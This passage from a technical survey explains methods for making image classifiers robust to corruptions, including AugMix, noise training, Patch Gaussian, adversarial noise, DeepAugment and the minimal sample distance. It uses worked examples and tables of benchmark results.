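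Training on one distortion gives little protection against others, so the edited pictures need variety. Applying many edits in a row provides it, but the picture soon stops looking like a photograph. AugMix keeps the chains short and averages them instead:

1. Make three copies of the photograph and apply a chain of one to three edits to each. The choice of edits, their strengths and the length of the chain are all random.
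2. Draw three positive weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. Its setting $\alpha$ is 1 by default, which makes every such set of weights equally likely.
3. Average the three edited copies, pixel by pixel, with these weights.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, again with $\alpha=1$, which makes every value equally likely. Blend the original and the average in the proportions $m$ and $1-m$.

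With $c_i(x)$ as the output of chain $i$ and $w_i$ as its weight, the result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and three chains change it to 140, 90 and 60. The chains' weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original image's share of the final mix is 0.4. The weighted average of the chains is $70+27+12=109$, so the final value is $0.4\times100+0.6\times109=105.4$. The first chain raises the value by 40, but the mixture raises it by only about five, partly because the other two chains lower it and partly because the original still counts for 40%.

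The same weights apply to every pixel. Mixtures are not always this mild. When $m$ is near 0 and one weight is near 1, the result is almost the same as the output of a single chain.

### The Jensen-Shannon loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label, which is 0 when that probability is 1. AugMix applies this loss only to the original photograph. It then makes two separate mixtures of the photograph and adds a penalty if the network's predictions for the three pictures differ:

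$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2).$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lists of category probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far the three lists lie from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

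Suppose there are two categories and the photograph shows a dog.

| Picture | Dog | Cat | KL from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| First mixture | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| Average $M$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

The divergence is $(0.116+0+0.087)/3\approx0.068$. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which borrowed the loss for vision transformers, reports that AugMix used $\lambda=12$, so the penalty is about 0.81. The network classifies the original correctly with 90% confidence, so the ordinary loss is only $-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$. Most of the total loss therefore comes from differences between the network's predictions for the versions of the image.

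If all three pictures get the same wrong prediction, the penalty is zero, so it rewards stability, much as ImageNet-P does, and accuracy has to come from the ordinary loss. The penalty also has an upper bound, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as the logarithm of the number of categories. Because the penalty compares three predictions, $\ln 3\approx1.10$ is a tighter bound when there are more than three categories. A plain KL divergence between the predictions for the original and a mixture has no upper bound, so one badly garbled picture could dominate a training step.

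Stability training used a similar penalty and raised the mCE in the 2019 experiments, but it made its altered copies only by adding uniform noise. AugMix's copies are far more varied.

Comparing the original with two mixtures worked better than comparing it with one, and adding a third brought only a marginal gain. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) points out that the Jensen-Shannon loss slows training because the network has to process three pictures instead of one. It dropped the loss, blended pairs of AugMix pictures by its own method, and got an error on CIFAR-100-C 2.3 points lower than with AugMix's loss. Hendrycks and colleagues include an option in their code to turn the loss off, which speeds up training but slightly lowers performance. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes AugMix training with the loss included.

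### Results on ImageNet

The table lists ResNet-50 networks from the AugMix study. Patch Uniform adds uniform noise to a random part of each image. Both versions of AutoAugment exclude the edits that AugMix excludes. The random version picks edits without a search, and it uses the same edits as AugMix but does not blend the results.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 80.6 | 57.2 |
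| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Random AutoAugment | 23.6% | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix lowered the corruption error on all 15 types, by 7 points (brightness) to 21 points (contrast). In earlier studies, training on noise had made networks worse on fog and contrast, a trade-off AugMix avoided. Adding the repainted images lowered the mCE by another 3.5 points but raised clean error by 2.8 points and made predictions slightly less stable. The paper gives the combined mCE as 64.9 in its table and 64.1 in its text. The table's 15 scores average 64.9, so that is probably correct.

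The clean-error comparison may slightly favor AugMix, which trained for 180 passes through the data, while the standard recipe that the study followed normally uses 90. The extra training probably doesn't explain the gain in robustness, because Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the settings of a version of AugMix trained for 90 passes, and the mCE changed little.

The released ResNet-50 has an mCE of 65.3, 3.1 points better than the AugMix paper's figure, at almost the same clean error. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) lists it beside an ordinary ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7. The gain is therefore 11.4 points, close to the 12.2 in the AugMix paper. *PRIME* also reports that plain accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.1% to 48.3%, so even the improved network mislabels more than half of the corrupted images.

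AugMix cut the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P by almost 20 points, and the rate fell on all ten perturbation types. The largest fall was on motion blur, from 62 to 30. The noise types improved least in proportion, and Patch Uniform did better on them, with a flip rate of 32 on Gaussian noise compared with 46 for AugMix.

Two of ImageNet-P's ten types, translation and rotation, are also among AugMix's training edits. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded edits that overlap with ImageNet-C but not those that overlap with ImageNet-P. The overlap hardly affects the result, since the average over the other eight types also falls by 20 points, from 59.5 to 39.5.

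### Results on small images and the ablation

On CIFAR-10-C, a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) mislabelled 26.9% of the images after ordinary training and 11.2% after AugMix. Its error on uncorrupted images fell only slightly, from 5.2% to 4.9%. AugMix cut the average error on corrupted images by more than half on all four network designs in the study, and lowered it for every corruption type and severity, though not always by that much. Mintun and colleagues repeated the WideResNet experiment ten times and got 27.0% and 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for AugMix, so the improvement was not due to chance in a single training run.

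Other augmentation methods reduced the same network's error on corrupted images much less. Mixup, which averages two photographs and their labels, lowered it to 22.3%. Adversarial training lowered it to 26.2% and raised error on clean images to 17.1%.

Hendrycks and colleagues then removed parts of AugMix to see which ones mattered. In the table, a single chain means the network trained on one randomly edited copy without averaging.

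| Training of the WideResNet | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Single chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Single chain with Jensen-Shannon loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixture without the loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixture with the loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random edits alone, the simplest part of the method, account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained on the small images of CIFAR-10-C. Mixing adds 3.5 to 3.9 points, depending on whether the loss is already present, and the loss adds 1.9 to 2.3.

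The ImageNet results look different from the CIFAR ones. Random AutoAugment, the nearest equivalent of the single chain, lowered the mCE by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.2 for AugMix. The remaining 7.7 points must come mostly from the mixing and the loss, but the published ImageNet results don't show how much each contributes. The CIFAR figures therefore aren't a reliable guide to how much the mCE would rise if someone dropped the loss on ImageNet to save time.

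More mixing does not always help. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends different photographs, raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the combination can produce a picture that looks like a third category. This is less likely with AugMix alone, which only averages versions of one photograph.

The same study added simple wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images, one pattern at a time, to see what kind of detail the networks depended on. The ordinary network's error went above 80% for some fine patterns, whereas the AugMix network made far fewer errors on fine and medium patterns and remained robust to coarse ones. This fits the results on noise and blur, and the finding that AugMix did not reduce accuracy on fog and contrast.

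### More honest confidence

AugMix also improved calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network correctly labels about 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Ordinary networks become badly overconfident on corrupted images, so a program that passes low-confidence cases to a person would miss many of the mistakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence into groups of 100 and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root-mean-square gap on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the four network designs, was 23.0% after ordinary training, 11.9% after adversarial training and 8.5% after AugMix. On clean images, adversarial training increased the gap from 5.7% to 11.0%, while AugMix reduced it to 3.6%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix networks made more mistakes as severity rose, but the gap for the combined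 predictions of several networks stayed roughly constant.

### Which edits AugMix leaves out

AutoAugment's original set of edits includes contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all five because these edits may overlap with ImageNet-C, and they added no noise or blur. Contrast and brightness are corruption types in the test, and the sharpness edit blurs the picture when turned down. The colour edit resembles saturate, one of the four extra corruption types for tuning. Cutout does not closely resemble any of the 15 test corruptions, so removing it seems to have been a precaution.

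This applies the benchmark's own training rule to individual edits, and *AugMax* (2021), which builds on AugMix's chains and blends, uses the same reduced set. It is easy to break the rule by accident, though, because the version of AugMix in the programming library PyTorch includes the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness edits by default. That version also implements only the mixing, so users have to write the Jensen-Shannon loss themselves. Two papers that report training "with AugMix" may therefore differ in both the edits and the loss.

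### Why similar edits remain

The rule removes identical operations, but a network learns from the finished pictures, and different operations can produce similar ones. For example, AugMix has no blur edit, but blending shifted copies of a photograph can produce an uneven motion blur. Suppose a row of black pixels has one bright pixel of value 200, and the three chains shift the row by one, two and three pixels. With the weights from the earlier example, the original has a share of 0.4, and the shifted copies have shares of 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12. The bright pixel becomes a streak with the values 80, 60, 36 and 24. Motion blur over four pixels would give 50, 50, 50 and 50.

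In Mintun and colleagues' motion-blur experiment, networks trained on blended geometric edits did well and those trained on colour edits did not, which supports this explanation. The experiment used CIFAR-10 images, where blended geometric edits may resemble motion blur more closely than they do on ImageNet. With PyTorch's default settings, a single shift edit moves a 32-pixel image by at most about two pixels but a 224-pixel image by up to about 16, and at that distance the blend looks more like a double exposure than a smooth blur. Shears and rotations still produce small displacements in parts of a large image.

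On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the corruption error for motion blur from 84 to 66, its second-largest reduction for any corruption. Random AutoAugment, which uses the same edits without blending, only lowered it to 82. The edits, which include shifting the image, therefore did little for motion blur on their own, so the improvement depended on the blending, AugMix's loss function or both.

Contrast shows the same pattern, with 79 for ordinary training, 75 for Random AutoAugment and 58 for AugMix. AugMix keeps autocontrast and equalizing, which change contrast, but Random AutoAugment uses them too, so they can't explain much of the gain. Averaging mismatched copies is a more likely cause, because it pulls light and dark values towards each other. In the row above, it shrank the gap between the bright pixel and its background from 200 to 80.

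Modas and colleagues found similar effects in their method, PRIME. It keeps AugMix's basic structure but replaces the nine edits with broad families of random filters, warps and colour changes. Blends of warped copies looked identical to zoom blur, and blends of colour changes looked like noise, although PRIME adds no noise. They attribute much of the improvement on particular corruption types to this mixing. PRIME lowered the mCE to 57.5 without the Jensen-Shannon loss.

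Learning from shifted copies to ignore blur is a real gain for anyone whose images are blurred. But AugMix's ImageNet-C score partly reflects how closely its mixtures happen to match the benchmark's 15 corruption types. By Mintun and colleagues' measure of similarity, AugMix's edits come close to many of these types, and its advantage over ordinary training shrinks but does not disappear on corruptions chosen to be unlike them.

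## Training with noise and with DeepAugment

A ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise of the right strength does about as well on ImageNet-C as one trained with AugMix, with an mCE of 64 against 65. The comparison favours the noise-trained network, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and AugMix adds no noise to its training images. But the noise-trained network also improves on several blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. Earlier experiments gave little reason to expect these improvements.

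### Training on a single distortion

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took a VGG-16 trained on sharp photographs and trained it for three more passes through ImageNet, with some or all of the images blurred. Besides defocus blur, they used camera shake, which smears each point along a random curved path, and horizontal motion, which smears it along a straight line. The table gives top-5 accuracy on the validation images.

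| Further training on | Sharp | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp images and defocus blur of four sizes | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp images and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Training on camera shake helped with every type of blur. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly hurt accuracy on straight-line motion, probably because a straight smear removes fine detail in only one direction, while defocus removes it in all directions. In the extreme case, shown in the bottom row, the network trained without sharp images and lost the ability to classify them.

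Gains from training with noise transferred much less well. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 broad categories such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on one distortion far outperformed human observers on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image, but not on one of the two noises, labelled only 11 to 14% of images with that noise correctly. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

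Their noise was very strong, though. For training, they picked the share of salt-and-pepper pixels from eight levels between 0 and 95%, and five of those levels exceed the 27% that ImageNet-C's impulse noise reaches at severity 5. Before adding uniform noise, they removed the colour and cut the contrast to 30%. The experiment shows that a network can fail to transfer between two similar noises, but not whether this also happens with milder noise.

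Stability training failed in the opposite direction, or so the settings suggest. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) introduced it to avoid a problem with ordinary noise training, which can leave a network underfitted (too poor a match even for its training data). The usual loss applies only to the clean image $x$. A second term compares the network's probabilities $p_k$ for each category $k$ on $x$ with those on a noisy copy $x'$:

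$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\ln p_k(x').$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried this penalty in 2019 with three noise strengths and three weights, without success. Their strongest noise, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, has a standard deviation of about 0.058, which is weaker than ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, at 0.08. Their largest weight was 0.1, compared with 12 for the similar penalty in AugMix. The failure may therefore be due more to these settings than to the idea itself.

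### Why noise training helps on some corruptions and hurts on others

Yin and colleagues argue that training with noise lowers accuracy on fog and contrast because of the scale of the patterns that each corruption changes. They use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into striped wave patterns, each with its own direction and spacing. Widely spaced stripes make up the image's coarse patterns, and closely spaced ones make up its fine detail.

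A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a network is to each of these waves. Take one wave pattern $U_{i,j}$, scaled so that the squares of its values add up to 1, and add it to every test image $X$:

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $v$ is a fixed strength and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. The colour of each point on the map shows the network's error on images with one wave added. The coarsest waves are at the centre and the finest at the edges.

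The map for an ordinary network shows high error almost everywhere except the centre. On ImageNet, some waves pushed the error above 90% while leaving the objects recognisable. Training on Gaussian noise greatly lowered the error for fine waves and raised it somewhat for the coarsest.

Training with noise probably makes a network depend on coarse patterns, which noise and blur leave mostly intact but fog and low contrast change. Photographs have most of their energy in coarse waves, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. If a coarse wave in a photograph has strength 100, a fine one has strength 1, and the noise adds about 5 to each, the coarse wave is barely affected but the fine one is lost.

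Two further tests on CIFAR-10 support this. When Yin and colleagues added noise made only of the coarsest waves, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. They also filtered fine detail out of images before a network classified them. This improved results on noise and blur but worsened them on fog and contrast, as noise training does, which is good evidence that relying on coarse patterns is enough to cause the trade-off.

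Adversarial training gives the same kind of heat map but loses far more accuracy on ImageNet-C. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Its accuracy was 4.6% on fog and 9.3% on contrast, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for an ordinary ResNet-152.

The account does not predict every result. The network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise did worse on fog, even though its heat map showed more tolerance of coarse waves. One plausible reason is that fog also reduces the photograph's own contrast, while added noise does not. Noise training is also only one influence on a network's sensitivity. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity from the gradient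 of a network with respect to its input and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

### Patch Gaussian

If noise over the whole image teaches a network to ignore fine detail, noise over part of the image might let it keep using that detail elsewhere. Patch Gaussian, by Lopes and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Choose a random point in the photograph as the centre of a square, with a random width of up to 250 pixels.
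2. Draw a noise strength (standard deviation) between 0 and 1.
3. Make a copy of the photograph with Gaussian noise of that strength and cut off values outside the valid range.
4. Replace the square in the original with the same square from the noisy copy.

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of a training image. With a very large square, the method becomes ordinary noise training. With very strong noise, it approaches Cutout, which blanks out a square and tends to improve clean accuracy on small images without making the network more robust.

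On the released ImageNet-C files, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, while clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. Adding noise to the whole image lowered mCE to 73.9, with a clean accuracy of 75.6%, and slightly raised the error on fog and contrast, both of which Patch Gaussian lowered. Heat maps and filtered images fit the intended explanation. Networks trained with patches still classified well from fine detail alone, unlike networks trained with noise everywhere.

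The training noise overlaps with the test, since Gaussian noise is a test corruption and shot noise is similar to it. By my arithmetic, the three noise types account for about 44% of the gain on the released files and over 80% in the 12-type version without extra compression. Lopes and colleagues chose the method's settings by testing on Gaussian noise of six strengths, and argue that this avoids overfitting to the benchmark. That claim seems too generous, because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's own corruption types.

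### Stronger noise and adversarial noise

Rusak and colleagues returned to adding noise over the whole image, and varied its strength to find the best value. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 on batches that were half clean and half noisy. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, well above the 0.38 of ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise. Training with this single value gave better results on the non-noise corruptions than training with a mix of the five noise levels in ImageNet-C.

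Accuracy on the released, compressed files rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and on Gaussian noise it doubled from 29% to 58%. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained InceptionV3 gained less than four points on the same files, so such a small gain isn't inevitable. The two studies differ in network, noise strength, starting point and use of clean images, and no experiment shows which difference mattered most.

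They then asked whether noise designed to cause errors would teach more than Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise training sets a small network, the generator, against the classifier:

1. The generator turns random numbers into noise, one pixel at a time, so the noise at one pixel is independent of its neighbours. The procedure scales each noise pattern to a fixed total size $\epsilon$.
2. Training adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss.
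3. Training adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on a batch with 50% clean images, 30% with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from earlier ones.
4. The two adjustments alternate, and a fresh generator replaces the old one three times per pass through the data.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the generator's, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon,$$

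where the classifier sees $x+\delta$ after the values outside the valid range have been cut off. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate $\delta$ for each image. Here the generator learns only a distribution $p_\phi$, and the noise is a random draw from it.

The generator finds noise that is more harmful than Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise of size 16.2 or less made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify half of the test images, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. After adversarial noise training, the adversarial noise size needed rose to 95.4, compared with 31.8 after plain Gaussian training.

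A variant lets neighbouring pixels influence each other within a 3-by-3 square, which produces small clumps that look a little like snow. The table compares these methods with the earlier ones. All the models are ResNet-50s, and their accuracies are measured on the released ImageNet-C files. I calculated the noise column from the published scores.

| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 types | 3 noise types | 12 other types | mCE |
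|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% | 77 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43% | 43.7% | 71 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 39% | 46.6% | 69 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 40% | 50.4% | 65 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% | 64 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 65% | 47.7% | 62 |
| Adversarial noise, 3-by-3 clumps | 76.1% | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% | 63 |
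| Clumped adversarial noise and Stylized-ImageNet | 74.1% | 52.6% | 61% | 50.6% | 61 |

Most of the adversarial search's gain over well-tuned Gaussian noise comes from the noise types, and it adds almost nothing on the 12 other corruption types. AugMix scores lower overall but about three points higher than the noise methods on those 12 types. Only the combination with Stylized-ImageNet matches it there, and that combination loses two points of clean accuracy.

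Training with Gaussian noise still raised accuracy by an average of almost five points on corruptions other than noise, and the pattern is close to what the frequency account predicts. Accuracy rose by 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur. It rose by 2 on snow, stayed level on contrast and fell by 2 on fog. Keeping half of each batch clean may partly explain why accuracy fell so little on fog and held steady on contrast.

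Rusak and colleagues put scores in brackets when the training noise is also in the test. They also bracket the version with independent noise at each pixel because it overfits to the noise types. They leave the clumped version unbracketed because they consider its noise different enough. That is hard to accept, since the clumped version scores 64% on the noise types, practically the same as the bracketed version, and about two thirds of its total gain comes from them.

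They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test types. It reached 46.4% overall, more than Stylized-ImageNet, but about three quarters of the gain again came from the noise types. Leaving the test noises out of training therefore changes little when they are replaced by speckle noise, which is nearly the same as shot noise.

### DeepAugment

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which creates varied training images without editing the photographs directly. It passes each photograph through an image-to-image network and distorts the network's internal computations as it runs.

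One of the two networks is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. The other is a super-resolution network, which produces a sharper, larger version of an image. For each photograph, the program picks operations at random from a hand-written list and applies them at random layers, either to the network's weights or to the values passing through it. The operations include setting values to zero, reversing their sign, transposing them and convolving them (replacing each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours). The resulting picture shows the same object with distorted colours, textures or outlines, and keeps its label. Each network yields one distorted copy of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies together with the clean images.

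DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 60.4, from 76.7 for the ordinary 2019 network. That matches the best result from noise training without repainted images. Adding AugMix lowered it further, to 53.6. Alone, the released version of AugMix lowered mCE by 11.4 points and DeepAugment lowered it by 16.3. Together they lowered it by 23.1, most of the sum, which suggests that the network learns largely different things from the two methods. Error on clean images changed little. On 200 ImageNet categories, it was 7.9% for the ordinary network, 7.5% with DeepAugment and 8.0% with both methods.

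The choice of damaged network does not seem critical, since the approach also worked with untrained networks with random designs. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested the method on real photographs and artworks, with mixed results.

DeepAugment adds no noise to the photograph and uses none of the 15 corruptions by name, so it satisfies the benchmark's training rule. It is much harder to tell whether its pictures resemble the test images than it is for Gaussian noise. Most blurs are convolutions, and a damaged autoencoder may well lose detail much as heavy compression does. But DeepAugment's operations act on a network's internal values, so the list of operations does not show which of the 15 corruptions the finished pictures resemble.

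## Measuring how similar training edits are to test corruptions

A network can learn to cope with motion blur without training on it, if some of its training images happen to look blurred. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mintun and colleagues, training on overlaid copies of translated, sheared or rotated images helped against motion blur, while using posterized, equalized or solarized copies did not. They then defined the minimal sample distance (MSD), which measures how close a set of training edits comes to a test corruption. MSD can be used to examine methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment, whose lists of operations do not show which corruptions the finished images resemble.

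### From an edit to a vector

Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure this kind of resemblance. Two copies of a photograph with separate random noise look alike, yet they differ at almost every pixel. Mintun and colleagues instead compare what the edits do inside a trained network:

1. Train a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with only the routine edits, so that its features do not depend on the methods under study.
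2. Pass 100 training images through it and record the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its category scores.
3. Apply an edit to the same 100 images and record the layer again.
4. Subtract the first list from the second for each image, and average the differences over the images.

With $\hat f(x)$ as the layer's values for image $x$, and $D_S$ as the 100 images, the vector for an edit $t$ is

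$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance between two edits is the Euclidean distance between their vectors. Subtracting the clean features in step 4 does not change this distance, because every edit acts on the same images and the clean features cancel. The subtraction only places the unedited photograph at zero, so that a vector's length measures how strongly the edit changes the features.

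Averaging over images loses some information. If an edit raises one of the numbers for half of the images and lowers it equally for the other half, the average change is zero, the same as if the edit had done nothing.

### Nearest sample or average

Training methods draw their edits at random, so a method corresponds to a cloud of vectors, and so does a corruption with random settings. The obvious way to compare two clouds is to measure the distance between their centres. Write $\bar f_{\text{edits}}$ for the average vector of the training edits and $\bar f_{\text{corr}}$ for that of the corruption. The distance is then

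$$d_{\text{MMD}}=\big\|\bar f_{\text{edits}}-\bar f_{\text{corr}}\big\|.$$

MMD stands for maximal mean discrepancy, of which this is a simple case. The minimal sample distance keeps the centre of the corruption but replaces the centre of the training edits with the nearest member of a large random sample $\mathbb{A}$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\bar f_{\text{corr}}\big\|.$$

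Mintun and colleagues compared the two on a case where they knew what the network had trained on. They mixed impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions, trained a network on each mixture and tested it on impulse noise. Suppose a share $p$ of the training images has impulse noise, with centre $f_I$, and the rest has motion blur, with centre $f_M$. The centre of the mixture is $p f_I+(1-p)f_M$, so its distance from impulse noise is

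$$d_{\text{MMD}}=(1-p)\,\|f_I-f_M\|.$$

The distance between centres therefore grows in a straight line as impulse noise becomes rarer, and with 10% impulse noise it has already reached 90% of its maximum. But the error and the MSD both stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. In a sample of 100,000 edits, the number used in the main experiments, a 0.1% share still includes about 100 examples of impulse noise, and the nearest of them will lie close to the centre.

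Mintun and colleagues expected this because networks can often memorise rare examples. Their CIFAR-10 training runs process about 5 million altered images, so even if only 1% are noisy, that is 50,000 images. But the MSD would be nearly the same if the share were 0.01%, and at some point rarity must begin to matter. The MSD also depends on sample size, because adding edits can lower the minimum but never raise it.

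The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a related measure that researchers use to judge how realistic generated images are, has a similar weakness. It compares the means and the spread of two sets of image features. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 70% generated images, some of them repainted in the style of paintings. Repainting half of the generated images worsened the FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet accuracy on clean and corrupted images peaked when 40 to 50% were repainted. This is only indirect support for the MSD, because the FID here measures distance from the clean photographs rather than from any corruption. It does show that training images can be useful even when their average features are far from those of the originals.

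The distance between centres is still useful for finding narrow methods. Patch Gaussian has a low MMD to the noise corruptions and a high MMD to the others. AugMix and AutoAugment spread their edits so widely that their centres are not close to any particular corruption. Mintun and colleagues therefore suggest that when a method has a low MMD to one class of corruptions, its gains may not carry over to others.

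### The test with 512 schemes

To test whether the MSD predicts errors in general, Mintun and colleagues made an augmentation scheme from every subset of AugMix's nine edits, $2^9=512$ in all. Each scheme applies its edits one after another or overlays separately edited copies. They trained a WideResNet with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C. They also calculated the MSD from each scheme to each corruption at each severity, then averaged both the error and the MSD over the five severities.

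The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the schemes by distance with their order by error. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlation for distances computed with the WideResNet's features and, as a check, with those of a VGG network. Both correlations use the WideResNet's errors.

| Corruption | WideResNet features | VGG features |
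|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
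| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The rank correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types. Its square is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is 81% for impulse noise but only 48% for the table's median correlation, 0.69. The MSD is therefore a good guide to which edits will help against noise and blur, but only a rough guide for weather.

Individual edits had the expected effects. Solarizing adds brightly coloured pixels, as impulse noise does, and schemes that included it lay much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur. Horizontal translation instead brought schemes much closer to motion blur, with little change for impulse noise.

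Mintun and colleagues suggest that the prediction fails for brightness because brightness is a single statistic that varies a great deal between photographs, so their features may represent it badly. The schemes also differ little in their error on brightness, which ranges only from about 6% to 7.5% in their plots, compared with roughly 20% to 50% for Gaussian noise. Small chance differences between training runs could change the order of schemes that are so close together.

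Pixelation and JPEG compression need another explanation, and Yin and colleagues' frequency account may supply part of it. Training with Gaussian noise greatly improves results on both, although neither looks much like noise, because all three mainly affect fine detail. The nine edits contain no noise, but some may also make a network rely less on fine detail without producing images that look compressed. Mintun and colleagues accept that a corruption's frequency content can affect the error independently of similarity.

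They then placed Patch Gaussian, AutoAugment and AugMix on the same plots, using AugMix's edits without its Jensen-Shannon loss. The three methods mostly followed the trend of the 512 schemes. AutoAugment was close to contrast, which it includes as an edit, and to defocus blur. For fog, however, AutoAugment's distance did not predict the error.

Running the same test on ImageNet would have taken some 82,000 processor-hours, because the study's ResNet-50 needed about 20 hours on eight graphics processors and would have to be trained 512 times. A CIFAR-10 network trains in 45 minutes to an hour on one processor, which is probably why the main evidence comes from images 32 pixels wide. Collecting the features for the MSD took about as long as training a CIFAR-10 network, so at that scale the measure helps explain results but saves no time over training and testing the network.

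### Choosing edits by distance

A correlation across schemes may have other causes. Schemes with more edits tend to have a lower MSD because their samples are more varied, and varied training images may reduce errors for reasons unrelated to MSD. The motion-blur experiment partly addresses this objection, since each of its schemes used one type of edit and only the geometric ones helped.

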